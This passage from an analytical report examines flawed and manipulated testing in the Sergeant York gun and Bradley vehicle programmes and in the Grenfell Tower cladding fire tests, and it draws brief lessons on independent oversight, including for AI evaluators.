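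But the evidence for all this is thin. The case study took the score and the account of the laboratory from a 1982 magazine article by the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who also wrote the Washington Monthly piece. Easterbrook attributed the choice partly to a wish to keep Ford in the defence business, and noted that four recently retired three-star generals were on Ford's team. GAO did not question the Army's preference for Ford, but said that both prototypes had many shortcomings and that developing both further before choosing might have been wiser. The allegation that the Army manipulated the contest remains disputed.

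### The decision to start production

The Army ran a "check test" from November 1981 to January 1982 to see whether Ford had corrected the faults found in the shoot-off. Ford had not corrected all of them.

At a demonstration for visitors at Fort Bliss that February, the turret swung towards the reviewing stands and sent officers scrambling for cover, according to press reports. A Ford manager reportedly blamed water from washing the vehicle. Another popular story was that the radar had mistaken a latrine fan for a target. Adam (1987) mentioned both stories in *The Sergeant York gun* but cautioned that not everything published about the gun was necessarily true.

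In May 1982 a Pentagon review board approved production of the first 50 guns. The highest-ranking Army official present was James Ambrose, who had overseen the gun's development at Ford Aerospace before joining the government, according to Washington Monthly.

The Pentagon's Inspector General later told the Senate that the Army had presented developmental data to the board in a way that made them look operational. The check test had included an operational portion, but the Army did not release the complete results until after the decision. According to the Department of the Army case study, the Inspector General also considered the figures for kills and engagement times overstated. He called the Army's assumptions optimistic but did not accuse it of fraud. The Pentagon replied that preliminary data showed the gun had potential, that the Army needed it urgently and that delay would cost money.

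### The reliability test that Ford helped to run

The Army had also planned a seven-month test of how often the gun broke down and how easily crews could repair it. Ford tried three times to show that its prototype was ready. During the last attempt, which included a 50-mile road test, the radar fire control was unreliable and the ammunition feed was unsatisfactory. In a cold chamber, the main computer behaved erratically below 25 degrees Fahrenheit, and the hydraulics leaked.

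The Army's test agencies concluded that the prototype was unsuitable for testing and abandoned the test. Pentagon officials said that some parts were close to wearing out after two and a half years of constant use, and that the prototype lacked features planned for the production model. This may well be true, but abandoning the test left the Army without independent evidence that the gun was reliable.

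The project manager and Ford then ran a smaller reliability test themselves, a GAO official told a Senate committee (Connor, 1984). Both had an interest in the programme continuing. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) recommended that the project manager send the Army's leadership a written assessment of the results before the Army ordered a second batch. The Pentagon declined to make this a formal requirement, saying that the Army assessed the gun continuously. GAO eventually recorded the recommendation as implemented, however.

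### What the Army told Congress

Since 1973 the Pentagon had sent Congress yearly summaries of operational test results, called Congressional Data Sheets. The summary for the Sergeant York, submitted in early 1984, covered a test of the gun's durability and reliability. The next table compares the plan with what happened, using figures from GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985).

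| | Planned | Achieved | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds fired | 15,000 | About 3,600 | 24% |
| Miles driven | 4,000 | Under 300 | Under 8% |

The Army ran out of time to fire the remaining rounds, and frequent breakdowns kept the gun from covering the full distance. The summary for Congress included only the fact that fewer events had taken place than planned. It omitted that the plan had been the minimum needed to answer critical questions about the gun.

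The missing miles matter because a short test reveals few of the rarer faults. Suppose a fault occurs at random, once every 1,000 miles on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 98% in 4,000 miles (1 − e⁻⁴) but 26% in 300 miles (1 − e⁻⁰·³). A reader who knew only that the test had been shortened could not have judged how much it might have missed.

The summary mentioned that reliability had declined during the test and blamed wear and a shortage of spare parts. It left out the testers' conclusion that the gun's built-in diagnostic equipment was inadequate. It also omitted every safety problem they had reported. One was a safety switch whose operating arm they had twice found bent. If the switch failed, the turning turret could crush someone against the chassis.

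Other weapons programmes also had poor reporting. GAO checked summaries for eight weapons from all three services and found important omissions or inaccuracies in every one. The Air Force had described some cruise missile flights as partial successes although the missiles had crashed. GAO thought vague instructions might be one reason, and the Pentagon agreed that the summaries had not been accurate or complete. The incomplete reporting on the Sergeant York is well documented, but no inquiry established that the Army meant to mislead Congress.

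### The reflectors of July 1984

By early 1984 the Pentagon's leadership had doubts about the gun. Ford delivered the first production gun about five months late, and the Pentagon's research chief told the Army not to order a third batch until it had solid results from realistic operational testing. The Army responded by testing three guns for five days at Fort Bliss in July.

Washington Monthly reported that the target, a drone helicopter, carried Luneburg lenses, which make an object easier to detect by concentrating a radar signal and sending it back towards the radar. According to the magazine, the gun could not find the drone when it had one lens, and hit it only after testers had fitted four. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert who had studied the classified results called the test "a total fraud".

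Army officers did not deny using reflective lenses. They said the lenses made up for the drone being smaller than a Soviet attack helicopter. The radar expert replied that the lenses added many times more reflection than was needed to do so.

The amount of added reflection matters a great deal because the strength of the returning radar signal is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ measures how strongly the target reflects and R is its distance. The maximum detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ. Doubling σ extends the range by only about 19%, and a 16-fold increase doubles it. Reflectors that matched a somewhat larger helicopter would have made little difference, but much stronger ones could have made the test far easier.

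The number of lenses is not enough to establish whether the drone, with its lenses, reflected more radar than a real Soviet helicopter. Each lens works best from some directions, and the testers put the four at the points of the compass, so they may have wanted an even signal all round. Published accounts do not give the two reflection figures needed for the comparison.

The magazine's account also conflicts in places with GAO's. The magazine described a test against only one drone helicopter, with no radar jamming. Connor told the Senate that the Army's test agency had credited the gun with engaging several air targets, with and without electronic countermeasures, and had also assessed firing at ground targets. The agency also reported problems with reliability, jamming at longer distances and keeping up with tanks. Connor did not mention reflectors. GAO later judged the test inconclusive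 because it was not realistic enough and produced too few results.

Another story is that the Army blew up a drone on command to fake a hit. In one version, the gun damaged the drone and a range safety officer destroyed it after it flew out of control, which would be an ordinary precaution. The detailed account in Washington Monthly does not mention any such explosion. The use of reflectors is well supported because the Army defended it, but the claims that the reflectors were excessive and that the Army faked a hit remain allegations.

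### The 1985 tests and the cancellation

Weinberger put off further production in September 1984 pending fuller tests. Time reported that Congress would release money for more guns only if he certified that the Sergeant York met or exceeded its contract specifications.

A developmental test from December 1984 to May 1985 compared the gun with those specifications. The gun met 141 of the 163 tested, but Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the gun averaged 36 hours between failures, against a requirement of 260.

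The operational test, from April to June, was the first attempt to see how the gun performed in a realistic battle. In a series of 30-minute mock battles, the Army protected friendly forces with either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun, and compared the forces' losses under each. The new gun would count as effective if it cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36%. The test produced 51 valid trials, and according to GAO, four groups drew different conclusions from it.

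| Evaluator | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The Army centre that ran early analysis | Looked at the trials, but gave more weight to over 1,200 separate chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| The Army's operational test agency | Used the trials, but left out some in which it judged that aircraft posed no threat | Met the criteria for protecting troops, but broke down too often |
| The Army Secretary's office | Used the trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
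| The Pentagon's new test office | Reviewed the same data | Better than the Vulcan, but did not protect troops adequately and was unsuitable for combat |

The Army's evaluations became more favourable as they moved up the organisation. The Pentagon objected to this description, saying that the first report was only a quick look and that the later evaluators had better data. That could explain the change, though the later evaluations relied on a measure that the first group had questioned because conditions varied so much between trials. Leaving out harmless aircraft is also defensible when the measure is friendly losses, but it reduced an already small sample.

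The groups agreed more about reliability. The Army's own test agency found that the gun was available for use at most 64% of the time, when the requirement was 90%. The agency estimated that counting time spent waiting for parts and paperwork would have lowered the figure to 33%.

The Army also accepted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering at long distance. It argued that these helicopters stayed beyond the range it had designed the gun for. This fairly answers a charge that Ford built the gun badly, but it was little help to the troops, since the Army had bought the gun largely to stop helicopters.

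Weinberger accepted the test office's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. He said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion on the programme, and he expected to save $3 billion by cancelling it.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

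Congress created the test office in September 1983, more than a year after the Army ordered its first Sergeant Yorks. The President appoints its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The first director, Jack Krings, did not take office until April 1985, the month the gun's operational test began.

The office does not usually run tests. Each military service has its own operational test agency, separate from the organisation that develops the weapon, and the director oversees their work on major programmes. The 1983 law and later amendments give the director several powers:

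- Test plans: a service may not begin the operational test of a major weapon until the director has approved the plan in writing.
- Data: the director may see any Pentagon records and data that he or she considers necessary.
- Reporting: the director reports to the Defense Secretary personally, without anyone in between reviewing the report, and sends Congress an annual report.
- Contractors: a developer's employees may take part in an operational test only in the roles they would have when the weapon was used in combat.

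Several of these rules address weaknesses in the Sergeant York programme. Ford supplied maintenance, repairs and data processing for the July 1984 test. Contractors might repair a weapon in wartime, but they would not process the data used to judge it. In 1985, the direct line to the Secretary gave Weinberger a second opinion that had not passed through the Army.

The director's strongest influence is over timing. The Pentagon may not move a major weapon beyond low-rate production (the small early batches) until the director has reported to the Secretary and Congress. The report must give the director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A negative opinion does not block the purchase, because the law only requires the director to report whether the weapon passed. GAO's 1986 report incorrectly summarised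 the law as requiring a favourable finding, which would give the director a veto.

In a draft report of December 1984, GAO proposed that the director should justify to Congress any decision to start production without enough operational testing. The Pentagon defended the existing arrangement, saying that its decision-makers had to weigh the risk themselves, along with the urgency of the need and the cost of delay. In its final report of June 1985, GAO accepted that the decision belonged to the Secretary, and asked instead for the director to tell Congress the implications of the missing tests. There is a good case for this division of labour, because a country at war might sensibly buy an imperfect weapon. A tester has no special authority to make that choice, but Congress needs to know that the weapon is imperfect.

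The law also requires an evaluation only before full production, and GAO warned that accelerated programmes could still begin early production without one. The Army had ordered 146 Sergeant Yorks, almost a quarter of the planned total, before any realistic operational test. GAO recommended enough testing to reveal major shortcomings before the first production batch. The Pentagon agreed in general but considered its existing guidance sufficient.

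Congress later added a separate requirement for live-fire tests, which the office also oversees, after a dispute over the Bradley armoured vehicle.

### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

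The case for the cuts is that the services already have their own test agencies. If the central office mostly repeats their work, a smaller one could meet its legal duties at less cost and with less delay. Critics, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that the reduced office could not properly oversee major weapons, and that this would put troops and taxpayers at risk.

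The Sergeant York case gives the critics some support. In 1985 the Army's final evaluation and the test office's evaluation used the same data but disagreed about whether the gun was good enough. The second review was therefore not redundant, and it required analysts who understood the trials well enough to challenge the Army's interpretation. Hegseth's order left the director's legal powers intact, but the power to approve test plans and obtain data is of little use without enough staff to examine them.

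## The Bradley armoured vehicle and the live-fire law

The Bradley is a tracked armoured vehicle that carries US Army soldiers into battle alongside tanks. In the 1980s the infantry version held up to nine soldiers and the cavalry version up to five. Both had a 25-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles, so the soldiers rode next to a large store of explosives. The Army had designed the armour to stop rounds of up to 14.5 millimetres, the size a heavy machine gun fires, but many anti-tank weapons could penetrate it. A dispute over how to test what would happen to the soldiers when one did led Congress to require live-fire tests.

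### What a live-fire test measures

The Pentagon began the Joint Live Fire programme in 1984 to fire Soviet weapons at American vehicles and aircraft loaded for combat. Until then, it had often bought weapons based on computer estimates of their vulnerability, according to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987). The last large series of live-fire tests on armoured vehicles was in Canada in the late 1950s, and the Army's computer models were still based on data from those tests.

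A "full-up" test uses a complete vehicle with fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid aboard. An "inert" test leaves these out or replaces them with harmless materials. Engineers can use an inert test to learn how far a weapon penetrates and where the fragments go, but the vehicle cannot burn or blow up as it might in combat. This matters for the Bradley because, as a GAO official told Congress, a hit on its shells or missiles could destroy the vehicle and kill everyone in it (Gebicke, 1987, *Army Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*).

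Even a full-up test measures only part of the danger. GAO gives the chance of losing a vehicle as

P(loss) = P(engaged) × P(hit, if engaged) × P(loss, if hit)

If the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of losing the vehicle is 0.14. A live-fire test estimates only the third probability.

The Army's general defence of the Bradley concerned the other two. General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, argued at a House hearing in January 1986 that the vehicle's agility and firepower would protect its crew, according to a record of his testimony reposted as *regarding bradley fighting vehicle* (2023). Agility and firepower could be good reasons to buy the Bradley, but they don't help a crew whose vehicle has just been hit. A November 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, also cast doubt on the claim about agility.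 It cited an Army simulation in which the Bradley accelerated more slowly than its predecessor and was more likely to be hit while crossing open ground.

### The first ten shots

In 1985 the Army fired 68 test shots at Bradleys and their components, ten of them at a fully loaded vehicle. It aimed all ten to miss the stored ammunition. Its testers thought they already knew what would happen if a shot hit the ammunition, and wanted to use scarce vehicles to test what they were unsure about. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Hopeless Hardware* quotes the Army's research chief as saying there were places where "we could destroy it in one shot".

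The choice of vehicle also limited the possible casualties. The Army tested the five-man cavalry version, although one hit on the infantry version could cause almost twice as many casualties.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) concluded that the tests had not given a realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability or of likely casualties. The Army's test report did not estimate the casualties or catastrophic losses to expect when a weapon hit a Bradley. GAO also found that the test conditions had influenced the results, which indicated "less vulnerability than should reasonably be expected", as quoted by Vinch (1986) in *Blasting the Bradley*. The Army repeatedly denied rigging the tests.

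To put the Bradley's results in context, the Army also fired at a comparable foreign vehicle, whose name GAO removed from its public report. The Army loaded that vehicle with American ammunition because the correct type was unavailable. The testers acknowledged in their draft report that the substitutes generally contained more explosive and might make the vehicle react more violently. Any such effect would make the Bradley look better by comparison.

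The testers thought the problem was probably not serious and said it could have strongly affected only one of the ten comparison shots. But the Pentagon left the reservation out of its December 1985 report to Congress. It said the vehicle had carried its full combat load and concluded that the Bradley was less vulnerable. GAO recommended that reports to Congress describe such substitutions.

### Burton's findings

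Air Force Colonel James Burton managed the live-fire programme for the Defense Secretary's office and monitored the Bradley tests. He reported that most anti-tank weapons did considerable damage and that the stored ammunition was a major hazard to the crew. Burton said the Army had avoided a catastrophic loss by aiming away from critical areas. He also warned about the gas from the fire extinguishers and about "vaporifics", the rapid burning of metal after a weapon penetrates aluminium armour.

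Burton judged each shot mainly by the number of casualties, while the Army's testers were more interested in damage to the vehicle. He estimated that a shot caused two to three times as many casualties when it hit ammunition. The ten loaded shots could not have established that figure, because the Army had aimed them all away from the ammunition. If his estimate is roughly right, a test that leaves out ammunition hits could considerably understate average casualties. Suppose a quarter of combat hits reached ammunition and each caused 2.5 times as many casualties as other hits. The average combat hit would then cause about 38% more casualties than the average hit in a test without ammunition hits (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.375).

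Ten shots would have been too few in any case. If ten randomly aimed shots had caused no catastrophic losses, the true rate of such losses could still have been as high as 26%, at the 95% upper confidence limit (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

### The Army's case for controlled shots and models

Thurman told the House hearing that the tests had been "open and above board". The Defense Secretary's office had helped to design the test plan and had approved it, and both the office and GAO had observed the tests. He saw no need to destroy vehicles to confirm catastrophic results that were already known, and he said that random shots "cannot produce predictable, usable data".

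The Army's argument about waste is reasonable if the purpose is to learn how a particular part of the vehicle behaves. An engineer who wants to know whether a fuel tank will leak has to hit the fuel tank. But Congress wanted to know how dangerous a typical hit would be, and random sampling is a standard way to estimate an average. The argument also justifies not firing a shot, but not leaving that shot's likely result out of the total.

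The Army planned to fill the gaps with computer models, which can cover thousands of possible hits and assess vehicles that do not exist yet. GAO agreed that models were useful but found that nobody had adequately checked them against real results. The models represented the causes of casualties poorly or not at all, but GAO thought critics had somewhat overstated how badly they predicted damage.

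Counting casualties was difficult even with real shots. Most of the test dummies were plywood figures costing about $8 each, which could show fragment damage but not the effects of pressure, heat or flash. On shot 38, the Defense Secretary's analyst counted five casualties and the Army counted three. The Army did not count a soldier with a burst eardrum as a casualty. Thurman pointed out that one of the generals beside him had suffered that injury in Vietnam and then won a medal for bravery in the same action.

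According to GAO, however, the Army's own research laboratory maintained in a paper that a burst eardrum could make a soldier unable to perform some tasks, although there was little evidence either way. The measure of blast injury used in the Bradley tests also tended to underestimate casualties, because it counted only blasts strong enough to carry a 1% risk of death.

### The story about water

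The popular story that the Army replaced the Bradley's ammunition with water seems to mix up two claims. One, usually attributed to Burton, is that the Army filled the fuel tanks with water so that they could not catch fire. The other comes from *The Pentagon Wars*, a 1998 television comedy based on Burton's 1993 book of the same name. In the film, Burton discovers that the ammunition contains sand.

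The closest match in an official record concerns an old M-48 tank rather than the Bradley. GAO recorded that the tank had water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition aboard during a 1985 live-fire test. Testers also loaded the burned-out hulk of another tank with real fuel and ammunition and fired three shots at it, each of which caused an explosion or an uncontrolled fire. GAO warned that the two tanks differed too much for a fair comparison.

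The story is therefore poorly supported for the ten main Bradley shots. Both GAO and the Army described the vehicle in those tests as fully loaded, and the criticism in the official record is about where the Army aimed. Some of the other 58 shots may have involved inert materials, since many were fired at partial vehicles or components.

Using inert materials is not in itself evidence of cheating. The blog Naval Gazing (2025) points out that engineers can separately study what sets off ammunition, and that a test with sand-filled shells costs much less to clean up.

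GAO reported that investigators did not conclude that the Army had deliberately chosen its aim points to make the Bradley look safer. The House Armed Services Committee attributed the conflict over the second phase to a basic disagreement about test methods. Deception in the Bradley tests is therefore unproven, although GAO's finding that the tests made the vehicle look less vulnerable is well supported.

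### Burton's four lessons for Congress

Burton retired in 1986 after the Pentagon moved to transfer him. That April, the Christian Science Monitor editorial *The Bradley vehicle's troubles* argued that transferring a critic would teach other officers to follow the official position, whether or not the Pentagon intended this.

Burton drew four lessons for Congress, which could apply to any developer that tests its own product, including an AI company:

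- Outsiders should be able to revise the test plan. The Defense Secretary's office had approved the Bradley plan, but the Army still chose aim points that Burton considered unrealistic.
- Outsiders should watch the tests in person and receive all the raw data. Thurman said that both sides agreed on the data, which is why they could argue about individual casualties on shot 38.
- Outsiders should write their own assessment in parallel with the developer's. The Army's count for that shot was three casualties, and a reader who saw only the Army's analysis would not have known that another analyst counted five.
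- Nobody should compromise on realism.

The last lesson is the hardest to follow literally because each full-up test is expensive and may destroy the vehicle, so testers can run only a few. As an interim compromise, GAO suggested that testers choose some shots by judgement and others at random. It also proposed that the Pentagon test whether cheaper, less realistic methods gave the same results.

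### The second phase

The Army began a second phase of tests in March 1986 but suspended it over a disagreement with the Pentagon about how to choose the aim points, as GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) reported that November.

The Army had proposed drawing an ellipse around the centre of the vehicle and letting the test director choose points inside it, saying that 68% of hits would fall there. The Defense Secretary's office replied that this was a statistical error. About 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the average when they vary along one dimension. Shots vary both horizontally and vertically, so the share inside the ellipse is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%. In combat data for one common anti-tank grenade, only 29% of hits fell inside it.

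The Army's ellipse would therefore have put too many shots near the centre of the vehicle. This was sensitive because of a controversy about moving less vulnerable components there. GAO found no evidence that the Army intended a bias, but considered bias likely.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed instead that testers choose the direction of attack and the point of impact at random, with impact points up to three standard deviations from the centre. Testers could discard near-duplicates and count an obviously catastrophic shot as a loss without firing it. This met the Army's objection about wasted vehicles while keeping the worst results in the total. However, every shot had to pass through the crew compartment, so the results could not represent hits on the whole vehicle.

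The Army adopted the method. GAO called the new plan the most detailed it had reviewed, with predictions for every shot and rules for handling departures from the plan. But the Army still planned only 12 matched pairs of shots to compare the standard vehicle with an improved one, using a simple count of which vehicle did better. At the usual 5% significance level, one vehicle would have to do better in at least ten of the 12 pairs. Even if the improved vehicle were truly better in three quarters of such pairs, the test would detect this only about 39% of the time. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) also found too few planned shots from some of the weapons the Bradley was likely to face.

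### Changes to the vehicle

The second phase covered two modified designs. The next table compares them with the changes the Army chose in 1987, as Gebicke described them.

| | High-survivability vehicle | Experimental test vehicle | The Army's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour | Explosive "reactive" armour and steel plates | Extra plates | Reactive armour and heavier plates than those tested |
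| Liner to catch fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missiles | Moved to safer places inside | Moved outside | Moved inside the vehicle |
| Gun ammunition | Moved to safer places inside | In separate compartments | Moved inside the vehicle |
| Fuel tanks | Not among the main changes | Moved outside | Not among the changes |
| Weight | About 60,000 pounds | About 60,000 pounds | 65,000 pounds |

The Army expected the changes to add $1.6 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost, and planned to buy reactive armour for 4,500 of its 6,800 Bradleys. Moving the ammunition addressed the hazard that testers had avoided in the first ten shots, but the chosen design was heavier than either vehicle in the tests. The original vehicle weighed about 50,000 pounds, and the Army had not yet tested whether the heavier design could still swim across rivers.

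### The live-fire law and its waivers

In August 1986 the House rejected, by 277 votes to 123, a proposal to stop buying Bradleys until the Pentagon had reported live-fire results, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 732*. That autumn Congress instead ordered more tests of the Bradley and passed a general law requiring live-fire tests of new weapons.

The law, now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, applies to major vehicles and other weapon systems with features that protect their users. Such a system may not go beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon has completed realistic survivability tests and reported the results to Congress. Testers must fire weapons likely to appear in combat, or equivalents, at a system carrying all its usual flammable and explosive materials. They must focus mainly on possible casualties and test early enough for designers to correct any faults.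 The system's own programme pays for the tests.

These rules settled much of the dispute in Burton's favour, but the law does not specify how to choose aim points, so a test that avoided stored ammunition might still meet much of the definition. Like the law on operational tests, the live-fire law requires a report to Congress but sets no pass mark.

The Defense Secretary can waive full testing by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The original law required this certification before full-scale development, according to the text reproduced by the National Academies. An early deadline makes it harder for officials to cancel a test when they expect a bad result. Since 2002 the law has allowed later waivers for programmes that formally begin at a later stage.

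Since 1987 Congress has required the Secretary to explain how the Pentagon will evaluate a system that receives a waiver. A 1994 amendment allows tests on components, combined with computer modelling and combat data, instead of firing at the whole system. The President can suspend the law in wartime.

The Bradley remained subject to live-fire reporting. In 2020 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was preparing a live-fire and operational report on an upgraded version. A more recent provision in the U.S. Code covers digital models and "digital twins" (detailed computer copies of a system) as tools for testing survivability. Testers still need real shots to check such models. In 1987 GAO doubted that live-fire tests would ever produce enough data to fully validate the Army's models, but it expected the results to show whether changes to a model improved its predictions.

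## The fire tests behind the Grenfell Tower cladding

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It climbed the outside of the building through cladding fitted in a recent refurbishment. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, and were the main reason the flames spread so fast. The plastic foam insulation behind them also contributed, according to *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report. Arconic made the panels and Celotex made most of the insulation. Kingspan supplied only a little of the insulation, but Celotex had copied Kingspan's approach to testing and marketing.

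The inquiry found that all three companies had deliberately misled the market about fire tests. These are therefore cases of proven deception, unlike most of the disputes over weapons tests.

### How a pass opened the market for tall buildings

English building guidance advised that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall should be of "limited combustibility". Plastic foam does not qualify, but a manufacturer could still use it if the whole wall passed a large-scale fire test under the British standard BS 8414. Inside Housing, a trade magazine, calls this a backdoor route.

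For this test, builders put up a full-size section of outside wall, with its frame, insulation, fire barriers and cladding. Technicians light a fire at the bottom to represent flames coming out of a window, and sensors record the temperature further up. The wall fails if the upper sensors record more than 600°C within a set time. The technicians stop the test if flames rise above the top of the rig.

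A pass applies only to the exact wall tested. Foam may survive behind a panel that stays in place and burn behind one that melts, so no insulation can pass the test on its own. But a manufacturer could sell far more if customers believed that its insulation had passed. Celotex calculated that between August 2012 and January 2013 it had missed sales of 70,000 square metres of insulation because it had no product for tall buildings.

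### Celotex's two tests in 2014

Celotex gave the project to Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate with no scientific qualifications. In November 2013 he warned his manager, Paul Evans, that the foam shouldn't go behind most cladding panels because "in the event of a fire it will burn". He wrote that doing the right thing would require "a complete re-education of the market", since customers already used Kingspan's foam in walls that nobody had tested.

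Roper estimated that a wall with the common aluminium and plastic panels had less than a 50% chance of passing. He put the chance at 80% with more fire-resistant panels and 90% with cement board, which Kingspan had used. Celotex chose the middle option and tested its wall on 14 February 2014 at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing company. Flames rose above the rig after 26 minutes, and the wall failed the test.

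The wall passed the second test, on 2 May. Celotex had used thicker cladding and narrower gaps between the panels. It had also added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the upper sensors and at the top of the rig, where heat or flames could cause a fail. It covered these boards with thinner cladding to keep the surface nearly level (14 millimetres in total, against 12 elsewhere).

| | First test | Second test | Celotex's guide for customers |
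|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | 100 mm of foam | The same | 100 mm of foam |
| Most of the cladding | 8 mm | 12 mm | 12 mm |
| At the upper sensors and the top | 8 mm cladding | 8 mm cladding over 6 mm magnesium oxide boards | No mention of the boards or the thinner cladding |
| Result | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Thicker cladding would have been a legitimate change if Celotex had sold the foam only for walls built the same way. The boards are much harder to defend, because nobody would put them on a real building only where a test rig has its sensors. Evans admitted that mentioning the boards would have revealed how unrepresentative the wall was.

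Celotex made several changes at once, so the result does not show whether the wall passed because of the boards. One Celotex employee recalled BRE's test officer saying that it would have passed without them. Even if the officer was right, customers needed to know how the wall that passed had been built. It is fair to call the test rigged because the inquiry concluded that Celotex had consciously manipulated the rig to get a pass.

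### What the report and the marketing left out

BRE's draft report did not list the boards, but it included a photograph that showed them. Roper asked BRE to remove the photograph and gave a false reason. BRE kept it, and Celotex decided not to insist in case BRE corrected the description as well. Two BRE reviewers approved the report without asking about the white layer in the photograph.

Customers saw even less, because BRE's shorter classification report had no photographs and Celotex sent some customers an abridged version of it. In August 2014 Celotex launched the foam under a new name, RS5000, and described it as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height".

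Celotex argued that its guide told customers the result applied only to the wall described. The inquiry called this disclaimer effectively meaningless. The description was incomplete, so even a customer who followed it exactly would have built a different wall from the one tested. The omission also affected assessments by Exova, another testing company, which used BRE's report in 2015 to judge on paper whether other designs would pass. Nobody told Exova about the boards.

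Roper's successor found out about the boards in October 2014 and wrote "WTF?" on her copy of the report, but did not alert anyone. In January 2018 Celotex withdrew the test, admitting "differences between the system as tested and the description of that system". In June 2018 a report by Barbara Lane, a fire engineer advising the inquiry, disclosed the boards publicly, according to Inside Housing.

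Philip Clark, the BRE officer in charge of both tests, denied knowing about the boards. According to Inside Housing, he suggested that somebody "going out of their way to deceive" could have got them past him. The inquiry did not believe him. Clark had signed for the thinner panels, which formed a conspicuous red band across the rig, and his head camera recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time". Roper had also asked him to photograph the area while workers dismantled the rig, which would have been a strange request if Roper was hiding the boards from BRE.

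Clark may have copied the description from the drawings of the first rig, which nobody had updated. The inquiry considered this possible but thought he had more likely left the boards out of the description to help Celotex. It found no evidence that he stood to gain personally.

Celotex had reported results selectively before. Since at least 2009 it had measured its products' thermal conductivity several times a day and declared only the most favourable figure. An internal memo discussed how to keep an auditor from finding out.

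### Kingspan's test of an old product

Kingspan based its claims for its K15 foam on one successful large-scale test in 2005, of a wall with masonry behind the insulation. In 2006 it changed how it made the foam. By October 2008, four walls containing the new version had failed fire tests. One manager had written that June that "we can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test". Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell the new foam while it looked for ways to improve the product.

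That October, the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a company that certifies building products, issued a certificate for K15 that cited the 2005 test. Kingspan had not told the BBA that the tested version was obsolete or that walls with the new version had failed. Philip Heath, who ran Kingspan's technical department, told the inquiry that the failures were not relevant and that he thought the BBA knew about the change from its audits. The inquiry found no record of the change in the BBA's documents. It also pointed out that the failed tests were the only large-scale tests of the version the BBA was certifying.

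Kingspan also influenced the certificate's wording. Heath suggested replacing the reference to masonry with "non-combustible" backing, which "might allow us a little spin in the future". The new wording made the result seem to cover steel-framed walls too. The certificate advised anyone planning a building over 18 metres to consult Kingspan, which almost always replied that K15 was suitable. In October 2020, Kingspan withdrew several of its K15 test reports, saying that the foam tested did not represent the product it sold.

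### Arconic's two forms of panel

Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat to a frame or fold them into "cassettes", shallow trays that hang on rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms under a European standard that measures how much a product adds to a fire. The riveted form received class B, a fairly good grade. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat, and the cassettes received no grade.

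Arconic treated this as a rogue result. Some doubt was reasonable, because the test used a single specimen and a classification required at least three, but Arconic did not repeat the test at the time to resolve that doubt. It told customers that the panel was class B in either form. The inquiry found that later tests had made the danger clear to Arconic by 2011 at the latest.

When the BBA asked for fire data in 2007, Arconic's Claude Wehrle sent only the result of the riveted test. He later argued that the cassette test was not a valid classification and that the BBA could have asked for more data. The inquiry called this disingenuous, because the contract required Arconic to disclose its test data and the BBA did not know the cassette test existed. It concluded that Wehrle had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA. He declined to give evidence in person, citing a French law that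 restricts disclosure to foreign proceedings, so the inquiry used his written statement and company emails.

Even the riveted result is doubtful. Wehrle wrote in 2016 that Arconic had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish what he meant, but thought the test specimen probably did not represent normal use.

### Why outside bodies did not stop it

Manufacturers paid BRE for tests and the BBA for certificates. BRE was a public body until it was privatised in 1997. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* quotes the inquiry as saying that privatisation exposed BRE to "unscrupulous product manufacturers". The inquiry concluded that BRE gradually became too close to its clients and sacrificed rigour and independence for "financial sustainability". AI evaluators can also depend on the developers whose models they test, for both money and access.

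The fact that manufacturers paid for their own tests does not fully explain what went wrong. BRE failed Celotex's first wall and kept the incriminating photograph. Siderise, which made fire barriers used on the tower, also paid for its own tests. The inquiry criticised Siderise's datasheet for claiming an endorsement that the testing company had not given, but found no evidence that Siderise set out to mislead anyone.

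The BBA relied heavily on information from manufacturers. One of its managers said the client normally decided what the BBA would assess. The BBA agreed to certify Arconic's panel as it left the factory, although the panel had to be cut or folded before use and the European test could only be done on the finished form. It also copied Kingspan's account of the 2005 test word for word into the K15 certificate.

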